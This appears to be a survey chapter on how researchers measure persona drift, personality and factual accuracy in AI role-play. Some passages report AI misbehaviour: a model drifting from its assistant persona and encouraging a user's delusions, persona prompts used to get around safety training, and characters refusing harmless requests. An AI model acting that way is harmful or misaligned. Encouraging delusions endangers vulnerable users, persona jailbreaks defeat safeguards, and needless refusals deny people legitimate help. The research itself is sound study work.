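Here A₀ is the answer before the conversation, Aₜ is the answer at turn t, and E is the embedding. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and smaller when they diverge. Suppose a lighthouse keeper first says that he keeps going because ships depend on his lamp, and later says that he is motivated by personal growth. If the cosine between the embeddings of the two answers is 0.7, the drift is 0.3.

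The measure doesn't require a judge, but it compares the character's later answers with its first answers rather than with its description. A keeper who gets facts about his own life wrong at the start and never changes his story therefore shows no drift.

A more serious problem is that a character can describe itself correctly and still not behave that way. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated students who had symptoms of ADHD. Five models, including GPT 5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played the students in nine-turn conversations about their school day. After every third turn, the student filled in a questionnaire about its own symptoms in a separate copy of the conversation. Three judge models that had not seen the persona also rated the symptoms visible in the last three turns.

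The students' own answers remained stable throughout, probably because the model can look them up in its prompt, as with the Q&A score of Abdulhai and colleagues. In free conversation, however, the judges saw fewer and fewer symptoms in the students described as having moderate or strong ones.

When Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues replaced the other speaker's free conversation with nine fixed messages about lectures, group work and homework, the drift fell by up to 97%. The students could evidently still show their symptoms when the conversation gave them a reason to. *Stable Personas* (2026), which found the same split between stable questionnaire answers and fading behaviour, suggests that a neutral listener may offer too little encouragement. Part of the measured drift may therefore occur because the conversation has moved on to other topics, while the persona remains intact.

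### Two models talking to each other

Many tests of drift use a second model as the conversation partner because it is impractical to have people hold so many conversations, but the partner can change the result. In one of Luo and Laban's examples, a client comes to a listener because she is overwhelmed by financial planning, but in her second message she asks the listener whether it has thought about creating a budget. The researchers use the term "echoing" for cases like this, where a character takes on its partner's role.

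Human annotators found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations, depending on which models took part. How stable a model looks can depend on its partner. When Qwen-Plus played the client, for example, the rate was 9% with GPT-4o mini as the listener and 33% with DeepSeek-V3.2.

Luo and Laban suggest three causes. A transcript shared by both models can be unclear about who said which line. Developers train models to give help, and rarely to play the person who needs it. Each slip also becomes part of what the other model reads, so it can spread back and forth. The researchers then relabelled the transcript so that each model saw which lines were its own and which were its partner's. After this change, the annotators found no echoing, although a judge model still flagged between 3% and 24% of conversations. The relabelling also reduced drift on most of the interview questions. For GPT-4o mini,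 the drift in how the character copes with stress fell by 0.042, or three quarters of a standard deviation. Since both versions had the same length limit, some of the original drift must have come from the way the transcript was written.

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, studied the partner's influence directly. They had models debate twenty controversial topics for twenty turns, one arguing for a proposal and the other against it. When a model debated a copy of itself, its messages started close to those of other models but ended in a region of their own, whatever the topic. The researchers compare these regions to attractors, the states into which a physical system tends to settle. The regions also appeared when neither side had a position to defend, so the debating roles did not cause them.

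The researchers then paired different models and measured how far each one moved towards its partner's usual end point. Let s be the vector for the model's last message when it debates itself, p the same for its partner, and m the vector for the model's last message when the two debate each other. Then

Pull = (m − s) · (p − s) ÷ |p − s|²

A pull of 0 means the model has not moved towards its partner's end point, and a pull of 1 means it has moved the whole distance in that direction. GPT-4.1 nano had the highest average pull, 0.665, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest, 0.266. The models also moved in directions unrelated to their partner's end point, so they were not simply converging on each other.

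Some of the change was visible in the text, as when Claude Haiku's partners picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself. Some models also moved away from the side they were assigned. A GPT model assigned to oppose proposals became more supportive of them as the debates went on, but Grok 4.1 kept its strong position throughout.

By the twentieth turn of such a conversation, a model has read more text than at the start and has also spent twenty turns with one particular partner. Either could lower its consistency score. The test by Li and colleagues has the same problem, because the partner had its own instruction, which the model gradually adopted. However, they also ran the test with no instruction for the partner and concluded that the competing instruction had not caused the drift. Luz de Araujo and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing the user's messages in advance,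 but a user who never reacts to the answers is unrealistic. Pairing each character with several partners would also separate the two effects.

### Drift in newer models

More recent models still drift. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) repeated the ADHD experiment with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6. They generated 1,200 conversations in which the student and a friend sent fourteen messages each, with DeepSeek always playing the friend. After every four messages, four judge models rated eighteen symptoms from 0 to 3, for a maximum score of 54. Without help staying in character, the students' average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6.

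The researchers tried three kinds of help: a two-sentence reminder of the persona, a repeat of the full description, and new advice from a monitor model about which symptoms to show more or less. They gave the first two either on a fixed schedule or only when the score had moved too far from its starting value. They gave the monitor's advice only when the score had moved too far.

| Help during the conversation | First score | Last score | Reduction in the later rate of decline |
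|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Reminder, on a schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Reminder, when the score had moved | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description, on a schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description, when the score had moved | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Monitor's advice, when the score had moved | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Repeating the description only when the score moved had no clear advantage over repeating it on a schedule. The effect of each repeat was also brief. When the full description was repeated on a schedule, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points between ratings if the student had just received the description, and fell by an average of 5.2 points if it had not. Each repeat stayed in the model's input for only one reply, so these results don't show what would happen if the description remained there.

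The monitor's advice did best by a wide margin, but it was based on ratings of the same eighteen symptoms that made up the final score. Some of the improvement may therefore be specific to the test, as with the characters that Abdulhai and colleagues trained on their own consistency measure. The monitor's target was also the student's first ratings rather than the description, so it would have preserved any mistakes the student made at the start.

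It is hard to say how much of the fall from 27.5 to 7.6 is a failure. A real student might begin by listing everything that went wrong that day and then spend ten minutes on one annoying group project. Leins and colleagues had no human conversations for comparison, so they couldn't determine how far the score should fall. But the models' behaviour changed a great deal within fourteen replies, and repeating information already in the prompt slowed the change.

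### When the persona leaves the prompt

When a persona seems to fade over a long conversation, the cause is sometimes a software fault. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) investigated an assistant called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and received automatic messages at intervals telling it to check for anything that needed doing. In February 2026, after a series of these checks, its user said hello and it replied as if Paul were someone else. When Fraile Navarro kept the persona in the system prompt on every turn, there were no failures in 46 attempts, including an exact replay of the original conversation. This counts against the obvious explanation, that the repetitive checks had gradually pushed the persona aside.

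The software had been sending the persona only at the start of a session. On later turns, the model received the conversation so far and a general system prompt that did not mention Paul. When Fraile Navarro reproduced this fault, 37 of 40 sessions failed, compared with none of 20 in which the persona was sent on every turn. All ten sessions with a single automatic check failed, so fifteen checks could hardly have raised the failure rate. But none of 20 sessions treated Paul as someone else when the last exchange before the persona disappeared was a friendly chat with a person, so the conversation could maintain the persona for a while without the prompt.

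Some assistants went back to chatting normally after the user corrected them. Fraile Navarro asked 18 of these who the user was talking to, and only one answered as Paul. All 17 assistants that still had the persona in their system prompt answered as Paul. (These counts use categories he revised after raters disagreed. Under the original categories, the counts were 0 of 18 and 15 of 17.) The conversation had seemed normal, so the loss of the persona showed only in the answers to a direct question. The opposite happened with the simulated students, whose change was visible in the conversation but not in their answers to direct questions.

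## Personality tests and the pull of the default assistant

A falling consistency score shows that a persona is fading but not what is replacing it. To find out, researchers need a measure that works both for the character and for the same model with no character assigned, such as a personality questionnaire. The best-known questionnaires measure the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry, anger and low mood). People rate how well statements such as "Values artistic, aesthetic experiences" describe them, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Their score for a trait is the average of the relevant ratings, after reversing the ratings for statements that describe the opposite of the trait.

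Chatbots can give ratings that don't suit their characters. In *InCharacter*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2023) asked a chatbot playing Zhong Li, a refined and mysterious man from a video game, to rate the statement about art, and it chose 1. Its ratings gave him an openness score of 2.3, although fans of the game consider him open. One possible reason is that the instruction to pick a number conflicts with the instruction to stay in character.

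### Interviewing a character

Wang and colleagues therefore turned the questionnaire into an interview. A language model reworded each statement as an open question ("Do you value artistic, aesthetic experiences?"), and a person checked the wording. The character answered each question in a fresh conversation, so no answer could influence the next. This time Zhong Li said that art is everywhere in his homeland and lets people feel deeper emotions.

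A judge model can score the answers in two ways. It can rate each answer and average the ratings, which gave Zhong Li 3.7 for openness, or it can give a single score to several answers about openness, which gave him 3.9. The researchers hid the characters' names from the judge in case fans' descriptions of them in its training data affected the scores.

They checked the scores against votes from a website where fans classify characters. For example, if more than 60% of voters called a character open, the correct answer was "high", and if fewer than 40% did, it was "low". They left out traits on which the vote was closer. A chatbot passed if its score fell on the correct side of the scale's midpoint, 3. Zhong Li's 2.3 is therefore wrong, and both interview scores are right.

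For 32 characters played by GPT-3.5, the best interview method correctly classified 76.6% of the Big Five traits as high or low, compared with about 63% for the plain questionnaire. It got all of a character's traits right 31.2% of the time, compared with 7.3% for the questionnaire. These results are old, and the scoring is lenient, since a 3.1 counts the same as a 5. Each character also has only one label per trait, although people change over a story. *ArcANE* lists InCharacter among the tests that do not place a character at a particular point in its story. Some questions asked about things outside a character's world, and adapting those questions made the measurements more accurate.

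### Describing a temper and showing one

An interview still relies on what the character says about itself, which may not match how it behaves. The simulated students with ADHD kept describing their symptoms accurately after they had largely stopped showing them.

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested for this gap in twelve models, including GPT-4o. Telling a model to be an agreeable person strongly raised its rating of its own agreeableness (a regression coefficient of 3.95). The researchers also gave the model moral dilemmas, then repeated each one with a user's opposing opinion to see whether it would change its answer. The agreeable persona had almost no effect on whether it did (a coefficient of 0.03, not significantly different from zero).

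Part of the problem may be the Big Five. Even in people, such broad traits predict particular actions only weakly, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, compared them with questions about specific intentions, such as whether the model means to turn over cards carefully in a gambling game. They tested eleven models on four tasks, with the questions and the task in the same conversation. Only three of 88 correlations between a Big Five trait and behaviour were significant, and two of those ran in the wrong direction. The questions about intentions did much better, with an average correlation of 0.40 on three of the tasks. (The fourth measured implicit bias, where models that intended to be fair gave more stereotyped answers.)

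But when the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the models' answers were no longer linked to how readily they gave way to a user's opinion. When both were in the same conversation, the models had apparently been acting on their earlier answers, which they could still read. Persona prompts made the models' descriptions of themselves more stable across conversations, but did not make their behaviour match those descriptions.

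Both studies used rating forms. An interview might predict behaviour better because its open answers contain at least some of the character's manner, unlike numerical ratings. Still, a good interview score is mainly evidence that the model can describe its character.

### Where a fading persona goes

A chatbot whose persona fades could become erratic, turn into some other character, or return to the default assistant. All three would move it away from its assigned traits, so the distance from those traits cannot distinguish them on its own. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave the InCharacter interview at ten points in their long dialogues and measured how far the chatbot's traits were from those of its character and from those of the same model with no character. Each distance is the average gap across the five traits, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the full length of the scale.

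Suppose a conceited hunter should score 1.5 for agreeableness and the default assistant scores 4.5. If a chatbot playing the hunter scores 2 at the start, it is 0.5 points from the hunter and 2.5 from the assistant. Dividing by the scale's four-point range gives distances of 0.125 and 0.625. If the chatbot later scores 3, both of these distances become 0.375.

The models' traits shifted away from the character and towards the default assistant, especially when the user kept asking for help with tasks. Erratic behaviour is therefore unlikely to explain the shift, but the result relies on the models' descriptions of themselves, so it has the same weakness as any interview.

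Han and colleagues compared six small models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The trained versions' self-reports showed higher openness and agreeableness and lower neuroticism, which gives some idea of the default personality. An anxious or quarrelsome character therefore probably has further to drift toward that default than a kindly one.

At the start, the characters answered harmful requests more often than the default assistant did, but by the end they had become almost as cautious. One model playing Mary Sibley, a witch from a television series, at first offered grim advice on staging a massacre for a TV show. After 102 rounds it refused, although the request was harmless. Such needless refusals became more common in the interview-style dialogues. The characters had started out refusing harmless requests more often than the default assistant,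 so a return to the default doesn't obviously explain this increase.

A character can also resemble an assistant from the start. When Wang and colleagues interviewed characters on Character AI, only 52.2% of their Big Five traits were on the correct side (high or low), about the same as chance. The answers sounded human but tended to please the user.

### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the default assistant in a model's internal calculations instead of its answers. As a model processes a word, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Each list can be treated as a point in space, and the difference between two points gives a direction. The researchers wanted to find the direction from other characters to the default assistant.

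They had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 roles that ranged from consultant to ghost. Five prompts for each role and 240 questions produced 1,200 replies per role. A judge model removed the replies that did not express the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over all the words of the remaining ones to get a vector for each role. They also collected 1,200 replies from the model as its normal self. The Assistant Axis is then

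v = average activations of the default assistant − average of the role vectors

A separate calculation, principal component analysis, supports this choice. It finds the direction in which a set of points varies most. For the role vectors, that direction ran from figures such as bards and ghosts to reviewers and consultants, with the default assistant close to the consultants' end. So the main difference between roles, as the models represent them, is roughly how much they resemble the assistant.

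To track drift, Lu and colleagues averaged the activations over each reply, giving a vector h, and calculated its projection onto the axis:

Projection = h · v = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + …

A higher projection means that the reply is closer to the default assistant. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If v is (0.6, 0.8) and an early reply has activations (5, 5), its projection is 3 + 4 = 7. A later reply with activations (5, 1) has a projection of 3 + 0.8 = 3.8, so the model has moved away from the default assistant.

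The researchers also pushed the activations along the axis to test the effect on the model's behaviour. When told that it was a debugger and asked its name, Qwen normally answered that it was Qwen. After a push away from the assistant, it answered as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years' experience. After a stronger push, it answered as a coder called C-17 who prayed to "the god of the code".

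The researchers then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested model, which had no assigned character, stayed close to the default when helping with code or writing, but drifted away when users talked about emotional problems, as in therapy, or pressed it about whether it was conscious. The user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variance in the model's position on the axis, but only 10% of the variance in how far it had moved since its previous reply. The drift therefore seems to depend more on the user's current request than on a gradual weakening of the default persona, although requests also change as a conversation develops.

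Drift away from the assistant can be dangerous. In one conversation, Qwen told a user whose family was worried about them that they were "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". To prevent this, Lu and colleagues set a minimum value τ for the projection. Whenever it fell lower, they added just enough of v to bring it back:

New h = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

In the example above, with τ = 6, the early reply has a projection of 7, so the method leaves it unchanged. The later reply's projection is 2.2 too low, so the method adds 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8), which changes the activations to (6.32, 2.76) and raises the projection to 6. The researchers did this in several neighbouring layers at once and set τ near the default assistant's typical value. In Qwen and Llama, the method cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that use a persona to get around safety training, with no overall loss on four tests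 of general ability. When they replayed the conversation about consciousness with the method applied, Qwen no longer encouraged the user's delusions.

None of the three models was among the most capable of its time, and the users were simulated. This research also measures departure from the default assistant, whereas most tests of role-play measure departure from an assigned character, so a high projection would be a bad sign for a chatbot playing Lestat the vampire. The axis also does not identify which character a model is playing. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, so a model could change from one to the other with little change in its projection.

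One of Lu and colleagues' examples does start with an assigned character, a broker who sells inside information. Qwen's projection fell when it was told to play the broker, fell further when the user asked about the broker's past, and rose when the user asked for explanations and practical advice. After enough of these requests, the projection was back in the assistant's normal range, and Qwen refused about half the time when asked how to get a fake passport. This is only one conversation, but it fits Luz de Araujo and colleagues' finding that models lose a persona faster when users ask for help than when they ask about the character. Limiting the activations would probably make a model worse at playing such a character. With the limit in place, Qwen still accepted the role, but its broker steered customers towards legal alternatives.

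### Why models play villains badly

If the default assistant is calm, agreeable and honest, models should have most trouble with characters who are none of these. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Moral RolePlay, a set of 800 characters in scenes from novels, with 200 at each of four moral levels: heroes such as Jean Valjean, flawed but good people, egoists, and villains such as Joffrey Baratheon. The models received a description of the character and the scene, and an instruction to perform as an expert actor.

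A judge model listed everything in the performance that did not fit the character and rated each fault from 1 to 5. The score is

S = 5 − 0.5 × D − 0.1 × Dₘ + 0.15 × T

where D is the sum of the fault ratings, Dₘ is the worst single rating, and T is the number of turns the character speaks. A character with two faults, rated 3 and 1, in six turns gets 5 − 2 − 0.3 + 0.9 = 3.6.

The average score was 3.21 for heroes, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop was between flawed but good characters and egoists. Yi and colleagues attribute the drop to safety training, citing the higher average penalty for negative traits (3.41) than for positive ones (3.16). Deceit, hypocrisy and selfishness had some of the highest penalties. In one scene, two scheming rulers should have sparred politely, but Claude Opus 4.1 had them trade insults and threats.

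They also argue that the Claude models, known for careful safety training, played villains badly despite ranking high as general chatbots. But a low villain score may just mean that a model is poor at role-play. The drop in score from heroes to villains is a fairer comparison, and it can be calculated from the scores that Yi and colleagues chart for 18 model versions in the 2026 edition. The table gives a selection.

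| Model | Heroes | Villains | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 3.10 | 2.79 | 0.31 |
| GLM-4.6 | 3.41 | 2.96 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 Max | 2.83 | 2.33 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.20 | 2.56 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.42 | 2.75 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.23 | 2.48 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.26 | 2.41 | 0.85 |
| Average of all 18 | 3.21 | 2.62 | 0.59 |

All four Claude versions lost more than the average, which gives the safety explanation some support. But DeepSeek V3 lost the most, and Qwen3 Max was the worst at playing both villains and heroes. The study did not measure how much safety training each model received, so it cannot show that more training goes with a larger loss.

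The trait penalties are also ambiguous. Among villains, loyalty had an average penalty of 3.74, well above cruelty (3.33) and manipulation (3.39). There is no obvious reason why safety training would suppress loyalty. Models may instead struggle with characters whose traits conflict, such as a murderer devoted to his master.

Another possibility is that models work from stereotypes. The Beautiful Minds newsletter article *What AI Gets Wrong When It Plays a Personality* describes research in which models played narcissists, psychopaths, sadists and Machiavellian schemers in almost the same way. Their answers showed less regard for moral norms than any real person's. If safety training had been holding the models back, their answers should have shown too much regard for those norms. The models also failed to distinguish between different kinds of good people, which suggests a general lack of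 subtlety.

Rarity is a weaker explanation. Villains make up only 2.6% of the characters in the full dataset, but egoists (27.5%) are more common than heroes (23.6%), and the scores had already dropped sharply for them. The scoring could have contributed too. Each turn adds 0.15 points, so three fewer turns would lower a character's score by 0.45, slightly more than the drop between flawed but good characters and egoists. Kindness may also be easier for a judge model to recognise than cunning.

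Training models to be helpful assistants probably makes them worse at playing unpleasant people, since the largest drop comes with selfishness, which is the opposite of helpfulness but not especially dangerous. Assistant training is a broader cause than safety training, and the comparison between models cannot separate the two. A better test would have the same model play the same villains before and after safety training, with the rest of its training unchanged. *RoleCDE*, by Lai, Song and colleagues, instead uses dilemmas in which the model must choose between a character's values and its own safety constraints.

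## Accuracy about the character's own life and world

A chatbot playing Harry Potter can match his temper and manner of speaking but name the wrong school house. If the character sheet doesn't mention the house and the chatbot always gives the same wrong answer, no consistency score will reveal the mistake. To find it, someone has to compare the chatbot's answers with the books. Researchers have done this with multiple-choice questions, by measuring how closely a reply matches a reference answer, and by checking each claim in a reply against the source.

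### Multiple-choice questions

*RoleEval* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2023) contains 6,000 four-option multiple-choice questions, in both Chinese and English, about 300 real and fictional people. For each person, 17 questions cover basic facts, such as abilities, relationships and experiences, and three require the model to combine facts. For example, one asks which event happened before Donald Trump invested in the New Jersey Generals, a football team. The model has to work out the sequence of several events to find the answer, which is the completion of the Hyatt hotel. Other questions have false premises. One asks why Leonardo da Vinci did not give his manuscripts to Francesco Melzi, and the correct option is that he did, while a wrong option is that he ran out of time.

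The model does not play anyone in this test. The prompt simply announces multiple-choice questions about celebrities, say, so the score shows what the model has in its weights and not what its Leonardo would tell a user. (The separate knowledge questions in *CHARM* have the same purpose.) On the English questions about internationally known characters, the GPT-4 of June 2023 got 76% right and GPT-3.5 got 58%. A model that guessed every time would get 25%. If GPT-4 guessed at random whenever it didn't know, it knew about 68% of the answers:

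(0.76 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25) = 0.68

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 are both long out of date, and the gap between them comes partly from how Shen and colleagues chose the questions. They kept a character's questions only if GPT-4 got between 30% and 90% of them right, GPT-3.5 got no more than 80%, and GPT-4 was at least 15 percentage points ahead.

The language of the question also made a large difference. Qwen-72B, a Chinese model, correctly answered 66% of the questions about characters popular in China when they were in Chinese, but 50% when the same questions were in English. LLaMA-65B, which was trained mostly on English text, correctly answered 53% of the questions about international characters in English and 33% in Chinese. Evidently, a model can give a fact about a character in one language and fail to give it when a user writes in another.

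### Overlap with a reference answer

A multiple-choice question shows the model the right answer along with three wrong ones, but in conversation the model has to produce the answer itself. *RoleLLM* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2023) tests whether models can do this with RoleBench, a dataset on 100 characters from film and television scripts. It includes 20,484 questions about what particular characters know and have experienced, with reference answers written by GPT-3.5.

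They scored replies with Rouge-L, a measure of overlap. It finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, though other words may come in between. If this series has L words, the reply has n and the reference answer has m, the usual form of the score is

Rouge-L = 2L ÷ (n + m)

Suppose a user asks Harry where he got his owl, and the reference answer is "Hagrid bought me an owl for my birthday".

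| Harry's reply | Shared words | Rouge-L | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hedwig was a present from Hagrid when I turned eleven" | 1 | 2 ÷ 18 = 0.11 | Yes |
| "Dumbledore bought me an owl for my birthday" | 7 | 14 ÷ 16 = 0.88 | No |

The correct paraphrase shares only the word "Hagrid" with the reference answer. The false reply differs from the reference only in that word, so it scores eight times as high.

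This makes one of RoleBench's main results hard to interpret. On character knowledge, a small LLaMA model that Wang and colleagues had fine-tuned on RoleBench scored 38.1 out of 100, ahead of GPT-4 with 32.3 and the original LLaMA with 25.5. The fine-tuned model had trained on GPT-3.5's answers to other questions about the same characters. It probably learned facts or stock expressions specific to those characters, because it scored only 25.7 on ten characters left out of its training. If it had just learned to phrase things as GPT-3.5 does, it should have done better on those ten as well. The reference answers are also not fully reliable, since experts who reviewed a sample of the dataset judged that 77% of the answers correctly captured the character's style, personality and knowledge.

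### Checking a reply claim by claim

The method of *FActScore* (2023) does not depend on wording. A language model splits a reply into claims that each contain a single piece of information, then checks every claim against a chosen source. The score is

Factual precision = supported claims ÷ all claims in the reply

Suppose that at Christmas of his first year, Harry tells a user: "I'm in Gryffindor with Ron and Hermione. I play Seeker, and Madam Hooch gave me my broomstick."

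| Claim | Does the first book support it? |
|---|---|
| Harry is in Gryffindor | Yes |
| Ron is in Gryffindor | Yes |
| Hermione is in Gryffindor | Yes |
| Harry plays Seeker | Yes |
| Madam Hooch gave Harry his broomstick | No, it came from Professor McGonagall |

Four of the five claims are right, so the reply's precision is 0.8. By the same method, the paraphrase about Hedwig scores 1.0 and the sentence about Dumbledore scores lower.

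Every claim has the same weight, which *OpenFActScore* (2025) lists among the method's basic assumptions. Harry could therefore raise his score to 0.9 by adding five trivial truths, such as that Ron has brothers. He could also score 1 by saying only "I'm in Gryffindor." *FActScore* warns of this second problem, since precision doesn't measure what a reply leaves out. If the model declines to answer, the reply doesn't count toward the average.

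Sadeq and colleagues therefore report the number of supported claims per reply (four for Harry's longer reply and one for his shorter one) as well as precision. Their dataset, built from film scripts and Shakespeare's plays, covers more than 2,000 characters from 1,152 storylines. It contains 72,000 interviews, divided equally among four tasks. In one task, the character answers open questions about its story, as when a user asks Hagrid for his fondest memory of Harry, Ron and Hermione. Another uses trick questions that mix up two stories. In the other two, the character is in a particular scene and either answers questions about it or continues the dialogue.

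Given a description and retrieved dialogue, GPT-3.5 had a precision of 0.76 on the open questions and 0.61 on the trick questions. Llama 3 8B had a lower precision on the open questions, at 0.70. Its replies contained more unsupported claims than GPT-3.5's, but also more supported ones, with an average of 7.7 compared with 5.8.

A claim marked "unsupported" may still be true. The checker in this study works from scripts, so if Harry mentions Peeves, a poltergeist who is in the books but not in the films, it will probably mark the claim as unsupported.

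### Famous, minor and nameless characters

Sadeq and colleagues found that precision fell as characters became less popular, and they chart this for the *How to Train Your Dragon* films. This is probably because a model's training text contains much more about Hiccup, the hero, than about his classmate Ruffnut. But the scripts also contain less about Ruffnut, so they are less likely to support even a reasonable guess about her. A single film series is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

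In the experiment described earlier, hiding the names also lowered GPT-3.5's precision on trick questions by 16 percentage points and reduced its supported claims per reply from 3.7 to 3.3. Lost knowledge may not explain the whole drop, because hiding the names could also have weakened RoleFact, a correction step in the tested system in which the model checks some of its own claims from memory.

Hiding names can also remove information needed to answer a question. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026), which uses ordinary question-answering tests, reports that removing key names sometimes made the right answer impossible to identify. One trick question in the role-play dataset asks Anakin Skywalker how his friendship with Spock influenced him during the Clone Wars. If all the names are hidden, nothing in the question shows that the friend comes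 from another story.

Peng and Chen hid only the character's own name and found almost no effect on accuracy. On the CharacterEval benchmark's five-point scale for accurate knowledge, GPT-4o's score went from 3.03 to 2.99, Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 3.19 to 3.18 and Llama 3.1 405B's from 3.01 to 3.03. Neither fall was statistically significant. These results suggest that a model with a good description depends less on recognising the name. They don't contradict the larger drop, since the models, questions and scoring were all different.

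However, no character sheet covers everything. If a user asks Harry what his wand is made of and the sheet doesn't say, the model has to get the answer, holly and phoenix feather, from its weights. The knowledge stored there makes the character accurate, but it also causes leaks, such as Harry naming his future wife.

A test that measures only accuracy can reward an answer that uses knowledge the character shouldn't have. In an example from Sadeq and colleagues, a user asks Tony Stark how he developed his Kryptonite suit to fight Superman, and he replies that Kryptonite is from the DC Universe, not Marvel. This is true, but Tony Stark has no way of knowing he is a Marvel character. Tang and colleagues guard against this by measuring accuracy separately on questions a character can answer and questions it should decline, then combining the two figures into a score that is zero if either figure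 is zero.

### Famous and invented characters

Another way to keep a model from using what it has memorised is to invent the character, as *FURINA* does for part of its test. *Fame Fades, Nature Remains* (Jun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compares famous characters with invented ones. It distinguishes a character's "parametric identity", what the model knows about it from training, from its "attributive identity", which consists of traits, values and relationships. A language model summarised fan-wiki pages into descriptions of 109 famous characters, and stories that another model had written for the study into descriptions of 102 invented ones. All the descriptions have the same 38 fields and are roughly 700 words long.

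Five models, including Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek-V3.2, played the characters, and GPT-4o rated them. In single interview questions, famous characters scored slightly higher than invented ones with every model, by 0.05 to 0.18 points on a five-point scale. In scenes with three characters and 18 turns, the invented characters averaged higher with every model, but the difference was significant for only two. In scenes of different lengths, the famous characters did worse relative to the invented ones as the number of turns increased. Jun and colleagues attribute this to the growing influence of the conversation itself. A May 2026 revision of the paper describes the effect of familiarity as negligible.

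The ratings measure the quality of the role-play, which is only partly factual accuracy. If a model playing a famous character makes an error about something outside the description, the judge may not notice. An invented character has no life outside its description for the model to get wrong. The finding is therefore compatible with lower precision for minor characters. It suggests that a famous name adds little to the performance when the model has 700 words of description, but it doesn't show that the model will get the rest of the character's life right.

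Models did substantially worse with characters who had bad morals or hostile relationships, much as they did in the tests with villains. Morals and relationships mattered more than the character's fame, while the Big Five personality traits made little difference.

Familiarity with the book did help in a newer test, *ACTOR* (Gao, Ju and colleagues, 2026), which asks models to predict a character's next action. It uses 17,560 actions and lines of dialogue from 143 literary works. The model receives a description of the character, the character's earlier actions and the current scene, then chooses the real next action from four options. With titles and names hidden, Qwen3-32B chose correctly 78.3% of the time, while two models built for role-play scored 57.4% and 65.7%. Adding the titles and names raised every model's accuracy, so knowledge of the book helped even when models had the character's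 description and past actions.

One of the hidden characters is recognisably Scrooge after his change of heart, pretending to be angry because his clerk is late. Qwen 2.5 7B had him punish the clerk, but in the novel he raises the clerk's salary. A version of the model fine-tuned on such choices got this right. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the larger Qwen 2.5 14B from 77.0% to 86.0%, and the gain was nearly the same on books not used in the fine-tuning. However, a language model wrote the wrong options, so the fine-tuned models may partly have learned to recognise machine-written options. The test also measures understanding of a character more than memory for facts.

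### Questions that contain a mistake

A model's knowledge about a character is of little use if the character agrees with whatever the user says. False-premise questions test this by assuming something untrue, as when a user asks Harry how he became a Slytherin. The multiple-choice question about Leonardo's manuscripts also has a false premise, but it includes the correction among its options, whereas in conversation the character has to notice the mistake without help.

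*Revealing and Mitigating the Challenge of Detecting Character Knowledge Errors* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2025) introduces RoleKE-Bench, which tests this with nine characters, including Isaac Newton, Beethoven and Martin Luther King. GPT-4o turned Wikipedia passages into 495 short first-person memories, such as Newton's "I obtained my BA degree at Cambridge in August 1665." It then added two different errors to each memory and turned them into 990 questions, which human reviewers checked.

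GPT-4o planted two kinds of error in the questions. A known-knowledge error changes a detail that the character could correct. If a question gives August 1663 as the date of Newton's degree, for example, the chatbot playing Newton should give the right date. An unknown-knowledge error adds something that the character could never have heard of. If a question says Newton's degree came from Tsinghua, a Chinese university founded long after his death, the chatbot should be puzzled or refuse to accept the question. DeepSeek-V2 judged the replies using an explanation of the planted error.

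The memories are of four types. For each type, the table shows one of Newton's true memories and the share of errors GPT-4o caught across all nine characters.

| Type of memory | Example | Questions | Known errors caught | Unknown errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | He took his degree at Cambridge in August 1665 | 600 | 39% | 55% |
| Relationship | He made an enemy of the astronomer John Flamsteed | 112 | 43% | 69% |
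| Attitude | He disliked his stepfather | 140 | 51% | 24% |
| Identity | He is a mathematician | 138 | 59% | 57% |
| All | | 990 | 44% | 52% |

GPT-4o missed more than half of the known errors and almost half of the unknown ones. It did worst on unknown errors in attitudes, missing three in four. This may be because a question about how a character feels prompts the model to give an opinion even when the character would never have heard of the subject.

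None of the 21 models did well on both kinds of error. Llama 3 70B caught 65% of the unknown errors, the best result, but only 33% of the known ones. DeepSeek-R1 did best on known errors, catching about 47%. We calculated that figure by weighting its scores on the four types by the number of questions, because the paper's reported average of 60% is higher than any of those scores. GPT-3.5 caught about a quarter of each kind. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

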